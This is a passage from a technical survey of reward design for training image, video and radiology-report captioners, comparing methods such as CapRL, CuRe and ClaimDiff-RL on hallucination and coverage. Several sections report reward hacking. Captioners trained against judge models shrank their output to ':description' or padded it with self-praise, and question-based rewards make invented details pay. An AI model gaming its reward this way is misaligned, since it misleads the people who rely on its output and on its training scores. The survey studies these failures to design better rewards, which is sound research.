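The same question can be drawn more than once, with its options reshuffled each time, which matters because small language models favour some positions in a list. The average score on five tests rose from 47.3 with one draw per caption to 48.4 with four, and eight draws gave no further gain. Xing and colleagues call the reward verifiable because the final check is fixed, but the reward also depends on how well a language model reads the caption.

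A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote five questions for each image. The images included photographs, charts and documents. Qwen2.5-VL-3B then answered every question with the image $I$ and without it, and the filter kept

$$\{(q,a) : V(q, I) = a \ \text{ and } \ V(q) \neq a\}$$

where $V$ is that model's answer. In practice, it answered four times each way, and the team kept questions with high accuracy with the image and low accuracy without it. About 75,000 images remained. In a smaller experiment with 20,000 examples, training on the rejected questions lowered the average score by only about one point, partly because the filter is strict and many of the rejected questions gave away little.

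The captioner never sees the questions, so it has to include whatever someone might ask about. Using one question per image raised the average on the five tests from 40.6 to 48.0, and using three raised it to only 48.5.

### More useful captions

Xing and colleagues tested the captions with Prism, a 2024 framework that works much like the reward. In Prism, a captioner describes an image, and a text-only model answers benchmark questions from the description. The team compared CapRL with two models trained on scores from a judging model, which saw the image and rated each caption from 1 to 5.

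| Captioner | ChartQA (charts) | InfoVQA (infographics) | MMStar (general) | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.6 | 40.2 | 46.4 | 39.9 |
| Trained with UnifiedReward as judge | 54.9 | 33.6 | 45.4 | 38.4 |
| Trained with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 71.4 | 49.3 | 47.7 | 42.5 |
| CapRL-3B | 80.5 | 64.8 | 55.0 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untrained | 80.2 | 60.8 | 55.0 | 48.3 |

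CapRL's 3-billion-parameter captioner matched one with 72 billion parameters. The answering model in this test was a fine-tuned version of the one that supplied the reward, which might have favoured CapRL. However, *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) also reports a gain on CaptionQA, whose questions come from a different source. The released CapRL model scored 82.6 there, up from 70.0 before training.

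The captions are also good training data. Xing and colleagues used CapRL-3B to caption 5 million images and pretrained new vision-language models on them. For a model built on a 3-billion-parameter language model, average accuracy on 12 benchmarks was 57.1% with a million captions from DenseFusion, an existing dataset, and 59.7% with a million from CapRL. With all 5 million CapRL captions, it was 62.0%. When CapRL recaptioned DenseFusion's own images, accuracy was 59.9%, so the gain came from the captions rather than the choice of images. The gain was largest for text-heavy images. With a million captions, accuracy on InfoVQA rose from 49.4% to 56.2%, while accuracy on GQA, which asks about photographs, fell slightly from 62.5% to 61.6%.

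### How the captioner exploited the judges

The two judges failed in opposite ways. UnifiedReward was trained on the short captions common in text-to-image datasets, and it gave short captions higher scores. The captioner's output shrank during training until it was only ":description".

Qwen2.5-VL-3B preferred long captions, and the captioner learned to add praise for its own descriptions. For a chart of the share of Republicans who think Donald Trump fights for their beliefs, the captioner gave the figure for ages 50 to 64 as 51%, but the chart shows 92%. It then added several paragraphs on the quality of its description, which it called "an excellent example of how to approach and describe an image".

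Xing and colleagues tested only two small judging models, which gave each caption a single overall score. That is too little evidence for their conclusion that rewards from judging models are fundamentally unreliable. In RLAIF-V, an open model judged far better when it checked one claim at a time. Xing and colleagues also argue that rewards based on overlap with a reference, such as ROUGE and BLEU, are poorly suited to long captions, but they report no scores for a model trained on either.

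### Why guessing pays

The CapRL reward penalises a false claim only if a question touches on it, and even then the penalty is small.

Suppose again that the woman on the phone is sitting, but not on a bench. Three four-option questions ask about the object she is holding, her posture and the colour of her coat. The text-only model answers a question correctly if the caption gives the right answer, and has a 25% chance of doing so if the caption doesn't mention the subject. The coat is hard for the captioner to make out, and it assigns a 40% probability to the coat being red.

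| Caption | Object held | Posture | Coat | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman talks on a phone | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| A woman sits talking on a phone | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| A woman sits on a bench talking on a phone | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| A woman in a red coat sits on a bench talking on a phone | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The invented bench costs nothing, because no question asks what she is sitting on. The guess about the coat raises the expected reward, although it is more likely wrong than right. With $K$ options, a correct guess gains $1 - 1/K$ over leaving the detail out and a wrong one loses $1/K$, so a guess with probability $p$ of being right gains on average

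$$p\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) - (1-p)\,\frac{1}{K} = p - \frac{1}{K}$$

With four options, any guess that is more than 25% likely to be right pays.

The incentive may be stronger than that. CapRL instructs the text-only model to rely strictly on the caption, and the worked examples in its prompt include the option "Can not answer based on the caption". If the model chooses this option whenever the caption doesn't give the answer, a caption that leaves out the colour scores 0 instead of 0.25, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward than leaving the colour out.

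The filter probably adds to the problem, because it drops questions that Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model CapRL trains, gets wrong when shown the image. If the model mistakes a blue coat for a red one, it will probably get the question about the coat wrong, so that question is left out of training. The remaining questions are mostly ones where the model's guess was right, so training understates the risk of guessing.

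Like other answer rewards, this one also encourages the model to read the picture more accurately, because a correct colour gets a higher reward than a wrong one. If this argument is right, captions should become longer and contain more guesses, but the share of false claims won't necessarily rise.

One of CapRL's published captions, for a photograph of a couple on a garden bench, looks like an attempt to cover every possible question. It describes the woman's dress as green, emerald green and greenish-blue, suggests that the man might be a naval or air force officer, and identifies some plants as "likely Allium fistulosum", a kind of onion.

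One remedy is to give some credit when a caption omits a detail. In CaptionQA, most questions have a "cannot answer" option, which scores $1/K + 0.05$, where $K$ is the number of options, while a wrong answer scores 0. Yang and colleagues intended this to favour captions that omit a detail over captions that mislead. But with four options the credit is only 0.30, so a captioner that is 40% sure of a colour still has a higher expected score if it states the colour than if it omits it. The credit would have to be 0.50 to discourage claims the captioner is less than 50% sure of.

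### Hallucination after CapRL training

Xing and colleagues did not measure hallucination, but later papers compared CapRL-3B with the model it started from. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from much of the same team, measured coverage and factuality, which is the share of a caption's claims that are true. Its image captioner has the same Prism scores as CapRL-3B. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured correctness on nine sets of images with a closely related method, in which a model splits the caption into claims and checks each one against the picture. Ye and colleagues reported caption length and DCScore, which combines correctness with completeness.

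| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | CapRL |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality (%) | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| Coverage (%) | 59.3 | 73.7 |
| Correctness (%) | 67.8 | 66.9 |
| DCScore | 43.3 | 48.6 |
| Average caption length | 131 | 403 |

The share of true claims hardly changed, rising by about one point on one measure and falling by about one on the other. The fall is small, though Tang and colleagues call it a significant increase in hallucination. Correctness fell on seven of their nine image sets, most on MME, a test of perception (65.8% to 62.7%), and rose on ChartQA (61.7% to 63.9%).

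CapRL's captions are about three times as long. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, each caption contains about three times as many false claims on either measure. This estimate is rough because the lengths come from a different set of images. Such an increase would matter to someone who reads the whole caption, but a score based on the share of false claims does not measure it.

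Tang and colleagues also report that correctness dropped markedly late in training while the reward kept rising. They think the captioner was inventing details that no question covered, as the argument above predicts. They did not sort the false claims by whether a question covered them, so this explanation is untested.

In their more controlled experiment, they trained Qwen3-VL-2B with a question reward alone. Correctness rose from 64.5% to 65.8% on ChartQA but fell from 82.3% to 81.9% on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images. Their own method adds a reward for claims that a judging model can confirm from the picture.

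Automated comparisons of overall quality also disagree. In CapArena, a judging model compares a captioner's output with captions from other models. Ye and colleagues found that CapRL training lowered the score from −34.0 to −50.6. Tang and colleagues, who used Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, found that the trained model scored well above the untrained one (17.6 against −6.9). These tests therefore leave it unclear whether the longer captions are better to read.

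### Adding time: CapRL++

In June 2026, CapRL++ extended the method to video. Some of its questions concern timing, for example when a man first opens a blue door. The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{questions}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{format}} + \beta\, r_{\text{length}}$$

Half of the format term is the share of timestamps that are well formed, and the other half depends on whether they are in chronological order. False timestamps can therefore earn the full format reward if they are well formed and in order. The length term is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens and falls to 0 at 3,072. Without it, captions kept growing, and more than 30% hit the length limit and were cut off. The length term does little to discourage guessing in a caption of a few hundred words, because a caption that short gets the full length reward whether or not it contains guesses.

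Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on images and then on about 20,000 videos, most of them under 30 seconds long. This raised its average Prism score for video from 41.2 to 47.5, above the 46.0 of a 235-billion-parameter model without this training. A judge-model reward did better on video than it had on images, reaching 44.7.

In this test, a language model compares the captions with detailed reference descriptions. The trained model's captions covered much more of each video, but a larger share of their content did not match the references.

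| Test | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 → 45.4 | 89.4 → 82.3 | 48.6 → 58.5 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 → 40.6 | 81.5 → 70.5 | 36.9 → 51.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 → 54.8 | 80.3 → 70.6 | 43.6 → 61.7 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of precision partly to occasional hallucinations and partly to true details that the references leave out. The second explanation is weaker for Dream-1K, because they had replaced its references with denser ones and relaxed the matching to allow for plausible extra details, yet the share of unmatched content still rose from 10.6% to 17.7%. This is the strongest sign so far that a question reward can make captions less accurate as well as longer, although a language model judged the captions against text, rather than people judging them against the videos.

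The captions were still useful for pretraining. Replacing GPT-4o's captions with CapRL++'s raised a 4-billion-parameter video model's average on eight benchmarks from 39.6% to 45.9%. Most of the gain came from three benchmarks that test whether a model can find when something happens, a task the captions' timestamps directly help with. On Video-MME, a general test, accuracy rose only from 68.7% to 70.2%.

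### Adding sound: AVCap

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AVCap*, published in August, apply a similar reward to video with its soundtrack. The questions are open instead of multiple-choice. A language model writes 20 of them from a reference caption, covering what is visible, what is audible and how the two relate. It answers each one from the reference and again from the new caption, and grades the match $s_k$ from 0 to 5. The reward is the average grade on a scale from 0 to 1:

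$$r(c) = \frac{1}{5 \times 20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} s_k$$

In theory this encourages guessing even more than CapRL's reward does. If the caption omits a detail, the model can't pick the right option by luck, so the omission earns about as little as an error. A guess that is nearly right may earn partial credit. As in H-GRPO, a captioner can also earn points by repeating mistakes in the model-written reference.

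Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni-30B on 60,000 videos with detailed captions, then compared three rewards, including the overlap reward that the CapRL experiments lacked. GPT-4.1 judged hallucinations and missed events on a separate test set. AVCap-Score uses the same question method as the reward.

| Training | Hallucination (%) | Missed events (%) | AVCap-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.4 | 23.9 | 53.0 |
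| Then BLEU-4 reward | 10.4 | 23.5 | 54.3 |
| Then one overall score from a judge | 11.6 | 22.9 | 53.7 |
| Then question reward | 10.3 | 22.4 | 56.9 |

The question reward reduced missed events by 1.5 points and left hallucination unchanged. The single judge score raised hallucination by 1.2 points, while the BLEU reward had little effect on either measure.

One possible reason is that 20 questions about a clip of roughly 15 seconds cover much of what a caption might mention. Each question favours captions with the right detail over captions with a wrong one, which may offset the incentive to guess. Reinforcement learning also lasted only 200 steps, which may have been too few to change the model's behaviour much. Supervised fine-tuning, which came first, had a far larger effect than reinforcement learning, reducing hallucination from 13.6% in the original Qwen3-Omni model to 10.4%.

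## 2026: scoring captions claim by claim

A question reward penalises a false claim only if a question covers it. An alternative is to check everything the caption mentions and reward the fraction that is true. For objects, this reward is 1 − CHAIRi, but a captioner can raise it by mentioning fewer objects.

Suppose an image contains five objects. One caption names four of them and an object that isn't there. Another names only one obvious object.

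| Caption | Precision (1 − CHAIRi) | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four real objects and one false one | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One real object | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

If the reward is 1 − CHAIRi, training favours the second caption. If it is F1, training favours the first.

The choice also changes when a guess pays. Let a caption name $n$ objects, of which $k$ are among the $m$ in the image. Its precision is then $k/n$ and its F1 is $2k/(n+m)$. Now add one more object that has a probability $p$ of being in the image. The expected precision rises if

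$$\frac{k+p}{n+1} > \frac{k}{n} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{k}{n}$$

and the expected F1 rises if

$$\frac{2(k+p)}{n+m+1} > \frac{2k}{n+m} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{k}{n+m} = \frac{\mathrm{F1}}{2}$$

A caption with no false objects already has a precision of 1, so adding an uncertain object can only lower the expected precision reward. Under F1, adding an object raises the expected reward if its probability of being correct is above a threshold, which is never more than 0.5 and is 0.4 for the first caption. F1 therefore discourages near-empty captions, but it still rewards some guesses that are more likely wrong than right.

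Nguyen and colleagues tested both rewards on InstructBLIP, using COCO's annotations as the list of objects in each image. They call the F1 reward the Object Consistency Score. They froze the model and trained only a prompt of 20 vectors that precedes the instruction.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | CHAIRi (%) | CHAIRs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.9 | 71.3 | 27.1 | 60.9 |
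| 1 − CHAIRi | 93.7 | 20.6 | 6.3 | 14.4 |
| F1 | 93.2 | 70.2 | 6.8 | 17.8 |

The two rewards removed almost the same share of false objects from the captions, but the CHAIR reward also removed more than two thirds of the real ones, while the F1 reward lowered recall by only about one point.

The size of the improvement is less certain than the contrast between the rewards. Nguyen and colleagues trained each model only once, and the reward closely resembles the test, since both count the same 80 kinds of object. When they replaced the annotations with an object detector's output, CHAIRs still fell, to 22.3%, but that detector recognises the same 80 kinds. InstructBLIP dates from 2023 and hallucinated in most of its long captions, so it had more room to improve than current models. Captions also shrank from 110 tokens to 81, which left fewer chances to name an object that wasn't in the image.

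A reward based on objects also ignores everything else in the caption. For one photograph, InstructBLIP described a pair of zebras playfully fighting. After training, it described several zebras, some standing on top of each other and others running around. Both captions name a zebra and no other object on COCO's list, so they get the same reward, whichever is right.

### From objects to claims

Several methods from 2026 therefore count claims instead of objects. An atomic claim is a statement small enough to be true or false on its own. The caption with the bench contains roughly four: there is a woman, she is talking on a cell phone, she is sitting, and she is on a bench. (Some rewards for radiology reports count clinical findings in a similar way.)

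Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to video in July. Their reward, CuRe, works as follows:

1. Gemini 3.0 Pro writes a reference caption for each training video and splits it into claims.
2. The captioner samples eight captions, and Qwen3-VL-235B splits each into claims. It sorts them into ten categories, such as actions, objects, attributes and camera movement.
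3. The same model checks each of the captioner's claims against the video and labels it supported, conflicting or uncertain. Only supported claims earn credit.
4. It then pairs supported claims with reference claims in the same category, using each claim at most once.

For one category, let $C$ be the number of claims in the caption, $S$ the number that the video supports, $M$ the number that also match a reference claim, and $C^*$ the number of reference claims. Plain precision would be $S/C$ and plain recall $M/C^*$. CuRe gives a supported claim only half credit if the reference doesn't mention it:

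$$p = \frac{M + 0.5\,(S-M)}{C}, \qquad r = \frac{M + 0.5\,u}{C^* + 0.5\,u}, \qquad u = \min(S-M,\ C^*-M)$$

The cap on $u$ limits how much recall a caption can gain from extra details. Without it, Gao and colleagues found, the captioner could raise its recall score with true but redundant details. They average $p$ and $r$ over the categories, giving most weight to actions, and combine them:

$$R = 0.7\,p + 0.3\,r - 0.2\,\min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ \rho - 1.5)\big)$$

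where $\rho$ is the number of claims in the caption divided by the number in the reference. The last term penalises captions with more than one and a half times as many claims as the reference.

Suppose the reference for a video of the woman on the phone contains four claims, all in one category. A caption also contains four claims. Three match the reference, and the fourth is a true detail that the reference omits. The table shows the effect of adding a fifth claim to the caption.

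| Fifth claim | $p$ | $r$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| True and in the reference | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| True but not in the reference | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| False (the bench) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Mentioning the bench lowers the caption's reward by 0.12 points, whether or not the reference says where the woman is sitting. The true detail that is missing from the reference also lowers the reward, because it earns half credit and the caption's average is above one half. The reward therefore penalises guessing, but it also encourages the captioner to mention the same details as Gemini.

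### What the reward added to CuRe

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-30B on about 78,000 captions from Gemini, then ran GRPO on 8,000 videos. The model's score on EventHallusion, which tests whether captions of unusual or misleading events are right, rose from 58.94 to 69.52. They give no score for the fine-tuned model before GRPO, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the reward.

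Two other tests, DREAM-1K and VCapsBench, do distinguish between the stages. DREAM-1K is scored more strictly here than in the CapRL++ results. In VCapsBench, a text-only model answers questions from the caption. Coverage is the share of questions the caption addresses, and the inconsistency rate is the share of those questions that the model answers incorrectly.

| Training | DREAM-1K precision | DREAM-1K recall | VCapsBench coverage | VCapsBench inconsistency |
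|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.35 | 38.32 | 71.49 | 14.30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.37 | 38.75 | 77.51 | 16.81 |
| Then one overall score per caption | 36.53 | 38.35 | 77.27 | 15.65 |
| Then plain precision and recall | 42.03 | 35.99 | 78.03 | 16.59 |
| Then CuRe precision only | 43.09 | 34.59 | 77.76 | 15.08 |
| Then CuRe recall only | 36.35 | 39.93 | 78.48 | 16.30 |
| Then full CuRe | 48.21 | 36.26 | 78.60 | 13.78 |

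Supervised fine-tuning made the captions more complete but less accurate. It contributed six of the seven points of coverage gained on VCapsBench, but raised inconsistency by 2.5 points. Training with the reward then lowered inconsistency by 3.0 points and raised precision on DREAM-1K by almost 17 points, but lowered recall by 2.5 points.

The net improvement over the original model is therefore smaller on VCapsBench than on the other test. The original model's captions gave wrong information on 10.2% of VCapsBench questions, the fine-tuned model's on 13.0% and the final model's on 10.8%. On this test, the reward mostly undid damage from the earlier fine-tuning.

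It is also unclear why full CuRe had much higher precision than the version that rewarded only precision (48.2 against 43.1). Gao and colleagues list the length penalty only for the full reward, so some of the difference may come from limiting the number of claims. Each result comes from a single run.

The examples are consistent with the scores. In one cartoon clip, the original model mistook the impact lines around a sack for spraying water and added that SpongeBob was getting drenched. The trained model described the streaks around the sack. Its captions also remained useful for answering questions. When Seed 2.0 Pro answered from the captions alone, its average accuracy on six video benchmarks was 53.7% with the trained model's captions, up from 48.1% with the original model's.

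### Where each method looks for errors

CuRe checks every claim in the caption. CCCaption, from Tang and colleagues, checks at most five claims per caption. It also adds a question reward like CapRL's, but with questions from four models instead of one. BalCapRL, from Ye and colleagues, checks every claim but gives credit only for things a person could point to in the picture.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) instead starts by comparing the generated caption with a reference caption. Its judge lists the differences, then checks the image to see which caption is right, so an error in the reference need not count against the captioner. *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes much the same approach, but its judge looks only for contradictions and omissions.

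Other methods prepare a checklist in advance. In Huang, Salekin and colleagues' *RubiCap* (2026), five models caption each image, and Gemini 2.5 Pro treats any detail that at least three of them mention as accurate. It then writes yes/no criteria for what the captioner missed or got wrong, giving triple weight to serious failures such as hallucinations. MVRCap, from *Towards Comprehensive Video Captioning via Hierarchical Multi-Dimensional Verifiable Rewards* (2026), uses about 40 questions per video. It also rewards agreement with a reference caption and penalises excessive length.

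These choices determine when an invented bench lowers the reward.

| Method | Checker | Checker sees the picture? | The bench lowers the reward if |
|---|---|---|---|
| CuRe | Qwen3-VL-235B | yes | the checker finds no bench |
| BalCapRL | GPT-4o-mini | yes | the checker finds no bench |
| CCCaption | Qwen3-VL-2B | yes | it is among the five claims checked |
| ClaimDiff-RL | Gemini 3 Pro | yes | the judge lists it as a difference |
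| VCap | a vision-language model | yes | it contradicts the reference |
| RubiCap | Qwen2.5-7B | no | a criterion covers it |
| MVRCap | a language model | no | the judge finds that it contradicts the reference |

Lu and colleagues argue that partial references are good enough. They imagine that a picture contains $N$ facts, that the reference states $m$ of them, and that a caption's $e$ errors fall on facts at random. The judge catches an error only if it concerns a fact in the reference, so the probability that all of them escape is

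$$\prod_{j=0}^{e-1} \frac{N-m-j}{N-j}$$

If the reference states 20 of 50 facts, a single error goes undetected 60% of the time, but three errors all go undetected only 21% of the time. Each further error lowers the chance that they all go undetected, so the best caption is the one without errors, however short the reference is.

This conclusion depends on errors occurring at random. A captioner probably makes more mistakes about small or obscure details, which references also tend to leave out, so more errors would go undetected than the formula predicts. Training could widen this gap by reinforcing guesses about subjects the references don't cover, the same problem Tang and colleagues suspected in CapRL.

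The results below compare captions before and after reinforcement learning. The tests differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. For CCCaption, coverage is how accurately a model answers questions from the caption.

| Method | Test | Content that is correct (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CuRe, from the fine-tuned model | VCapsBench (video) | 83.2 → 86.2 | 77.5 → 78.6 |
| VCap | DecapBench (images) | 82.7 → 86.4 | 55.6 → 60.9 |
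| VCap | VCapsBench (video) | 88.2 → 86.3 | 71.7 → 83.6 |
| CCCaption | averages over nine image sets | 70.2 → 70.6 | 50.1 → 52.8 |

VCap improved both coverage and accuracy on images. On video, coverage rose by 12 points, but a larger share of the content was wrong, and the number of questions with wrong information rose from 8.5 to 11.4 per 100. One possible reason is that a reference covers a smaller part of a video than of a photograph, so more errors can go undetected. Lu and colleagues tried to limit this by also scoring a caption of one random segment of each video.

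Tang and colleagues gave the correctness reward 95% of the weight, yet correctness rose by only 0.4 points. This may be partly because the method checked at most five claims in a long caption. Both rewards are still needed. On OCRBench, training on correctness alone raised correctness from 82.3% to 83.6%, but accuracy on questions answered from the captions fell from 50.2% to 40.5%. With both rewards, correctness was 83.1% and accuracy was 55.3%.

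### Choosing between false claims and missing facts

*ClaimDiff-RL* shows that developers can adjust this balance. The judge marks errors in both captions, including omissions, and rates how serious they are. Let $E_A$ be the weighted number of errors in the captioner's output, $E_B$ the number in the reference, $D$ the number of differences and $W$ the largest weight. One version of the reward is

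$$r = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{E_A - E_B}{2WD}$$

A caption that is as accurate and complete as the reference scores 0.5. A second version, $1 - E_A/(WD)$, ignores the reference's errors. In the experiments, the first version produced longer captions with fewer omissions, while the second was better at reducing hallucination. Both give a neutral reward when the judge finds no differences, so that a very short caption cannot get full marks by leaving nothing to compare. Repeated hedging, such as "possibly" or "might be", also incurs a penalty.

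In the first version, the seriousness weights change the balance between false claims and missing facts. On 160 images with human-written captions, equal weights led to an average of 2.18 false claims and 0.49 missing facts per caption. When the most serious errors counted 1.6 times as much as the mildest, the averages were 1.60 and 0.76. When they counted twice as much, the averages were 1.32 and 0.92. Captions therefore left out about one more fact for every two false claims removed. The right balance depends on the reader. Someone using captions to search a photo collection might accept more false claims than someone who cannot see the picture.

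A single overall score hides this choice. In the same experiments, Gemini scored whole captions from 0 to 10, and the captioner soon learned to write much shorter ones. Hallucination fell, but omissions rose. The F1 score for counting objects dropped from 44.1 to 31.1 when the judge had no reference caption and to 37.0 when it had one. The first version of the ClaimDiff reward raised the score to 49.8.

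Overall scores don't always have this effect. In CuRe's comparison, a whole-caption score lowered inconsistency with almost no loss of coverage, while in the AVCap experiments one reduced missed events but increased hallucination. Like the two CapRL judges that favoured opposite lengths, these results suggest that the direction of the effect depends on the judge. Scoring claims separately at least lets developers see the trade-off between coverage and hallucination and adjust it.

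### True statements of little use

A captioner can also raise its precision with uninformative statements that are hard to fault. When Ye and colleagues removed the rule that a claim must concern something a person could point to, their model described three stone blocks at length and called the image "a testament to the power of appreciation for the natural world". The rule discourages such filler, but it also gives no direct credit for reasonable inferences, such as that a photograph shows a wedding.

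Their full reward combines precision, recall and a fluency score, which drops to zero if the caption is less than half or more than twice as long as the reference. They normalise each of the three within the group before adding them, as Faithful GRPO does. Otherwise, if the eight captions for an image differed a lot in recall but little in precision, their ranking would depend almost entirely on recall.

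The table shows how Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored on the same three tests used for CapRL when one part was removed at a time.

| Version | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Full reward | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Without precision | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| Without recall | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |
| Without fluency | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |
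| Without the pointing rule | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |
| Without the length limits | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 | 81 |

Removing the recall reward made surprisingly little difference, whereas the CHAIR reward on its own had severely reduced recall in InstructBLIP. The lower length limit probably explains this. Without length limits, captions shrank to 81 tokens even with the recall reward, and adding only an upper limit gave 80 tokens. A minimum length can therefore keep captions from covering too little, and in this experiment it worked better than rewarding recall.

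The version without the fluency score had the highest DCScore and CaptionQA results but a much worse CapArena score. Removing the fluency score also removed the length limits, which act through it, and the captions nearly tripled in length. The added length may have hurt the CapArena score as much as the style did. None of the three tests reports false claims separately, so these experiments provide better evidence about the overall balance than about hallucination.

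Huang and colleagues controlled for length by asking for captions of no more than 100 words. Under that limit, RubiCap training raised CaptionQA scores by 12.0 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 9.5 for the 3B model, so the captions held more useful information. When Ye and colleagues tested the released models without a word limit, the gains were only about one point each. DCScore rose from 46.0 to 50.5 for the 7B model but did not improve for the 3B model (43.3 to 43.0).

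Checklists also helped to prevent captions from praising themselves, because such praise satisfies no criterion about what is in the picture. For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained models on an overall score from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which compared each caption with a reference. On most test images, the smaller models produced little more than assurances that the description was correct and complete. In CapArena's comparisons, the 3B version beat the untrained model only 7.8% of the time.

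### When one family of models writes, checks and grades

All the claim-based methods use models as judges, often from the same family as the captioner or the model that wrote the reference captions. For ClaimDiff-RL, Gemini wrote the fine-tuning captions and references, judged the captions during training, and counted the errors in the test. For CCCaption, Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B and used the same model to judge correctness, and a larger Qwen model judged the final CapArena comparisons.

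Training can go wrong if the captioner and the checker make the same mistakes. Suppose a claim is 40% likely to be true and the checker accepts 95% of true claims. If it also accepts 10% of false claims, the average reward for the claim is $0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.44$. If it instead accepts half of false claims because it shares the captioner's misreading, the average reward rises to 0.68. Training will then reinforce the claims that both models get wrong, and a grader from the same model family may count the result as an improvement.

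Some of the evidence reduces this concern. Gao and colleagues trained with Qwen and Gemini but evaluated with GPT-based matching on EventHallusion and used Seed 2.0 Pro to answer questions from captions. In Huang and colleagues' blind ranking, GPT-5.4 gave RubiCap-7B the lowest hallucination penalty among models of up to 72 billion parameters. RubiCap-7B also ranked first with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as judges, and in a study with human experts. The gains therefore do not depend on a single judge, although ranking whole captions gives weaker evidence about false claims than counting them would.

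For *ClaimDiff-RL*, three experts checked about 300 of Gemini's verdicts on hallucinations and missing facts and judged 87% correct. This check gives little idea of how many errors Gemini overlooked. That number could be large, because Gemini found 1.52 hallucinations per caption when it had a human-written reference but only 0.97 when it had the image alone. GPT-5.2 and Gemini agreed moderately on which captions had more hallucinations (a rank correlation of 0.54) and less well on missing facts (0.33). *ClaimDiff-RL* concludes that its main result doesn't depend on a single judge, which is plausible for large differences between rewards but less so for small ones.

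A judge from another company also cannot reveal mistakes that most current models share, such as miscounting objects in a crowded scene. Rewards based on human annotations, like the one in Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment, avoid this problem but cover far fewer kinds of error.

A direct test would train the same captioner with checkers from different families and have people count the false claims in each version's captions. Ye and colleagues came closest by changing the training judge, and their method still worked, but all three judges were OpenAI models and the tests were automatic. Gao and colleagues could not try many checkers because a single training run with CuRe took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

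## Multimodal summaries and radiology reports, 2019 to 2026

A radiology report reduces a scan to a few sentences that other doctors act on. If a model reports a collapsed lung that the X-ray doesn't show, a patient may be treated for it, and if it leaves out a real one, the patient may go untreated. People read summaries of videos and long documents to avoid going through the originals, so they are unlikely to notice an invented detail.

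Most research on radiology reports uses chest X-rays, largely because of MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of about 377,000 images and the radiologists' reports on them. The rewards for report writing described below all compare the model's output with the radiologist's report or with labels taken from it, not with the X-ray itself.

### Comparing findings instead of words

By 2019, researchers were using BLEU-4 as the reward to train models that write radiology reports. But much of a report is stock phrases about normal anatomy, so a model can match most of the reference's wording and still get the one abnormal finding wrong.

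Miura and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, rewarded a model when the clinical content of its reports matched that of the reference reports. A program extracts medical terms such as "effusion" (a build-up of fluid) from the generated and reference reports and computes F1 for the terms they share. Shared terms alone can't distinguish "effusion" from "no effusion", so a second version also uses an inference model to check whether the sentences around the terms contradict each other. They added a text-similarity reward and kept some of the likelihood loss so that the reports stayed readable. People who compared the reports found those from the reward-trained model more complete and consistent.

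*Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck et al., 2022) bases its reward on RadGraph, a model that turns a report into a graph. For "small pleural effusion", the graph records an effusion as present, links it to the pleura (the lining of the lungs) as its location, and marks "small" as describing it. The reward is the F1 score between the graphs of the generated and reference reports. Invented findings lower precision and missed findings lower recall, so RadGraph F1 should be a better reward than BLEU.

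### Four rewards for the same model

Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with RadVLM, a chest X-ray model that they had fine-tuned from Qwen3-VL-8B. They ran GRPO with four different rewards:

- RadGraph F1.
- BERTScore, the word-vector comparison that MOCHa also used.
- GLEU, a word-overlap metric from machine translation.
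- RadCliQ, which combines RadGraph F1, BERTScore, BLEU and a comparison of diagnoses, with weights chosen to agree with radiologists' judgements.

The table shows five of their seven metrics and the average report length. CheXbert is a classifier that extracts 14 labels, such as pneumonia, from a report. GREEN uses a language model to find clinically significant errors and matching findings. A lower score is better only for RadCliQ.

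| Reward | ROUGE-L | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | RadCliQ | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 26.0 | 49.0 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 1.14 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 29.9 | 57.0 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 0.86 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 29.0 | 56.5 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 0.93 | 206 |
| GLEU | 29.8 | 56.0 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 0.92 | 209 |
| RadGraph F1 | 22.8 | 34.1 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 1.20 | 93 |

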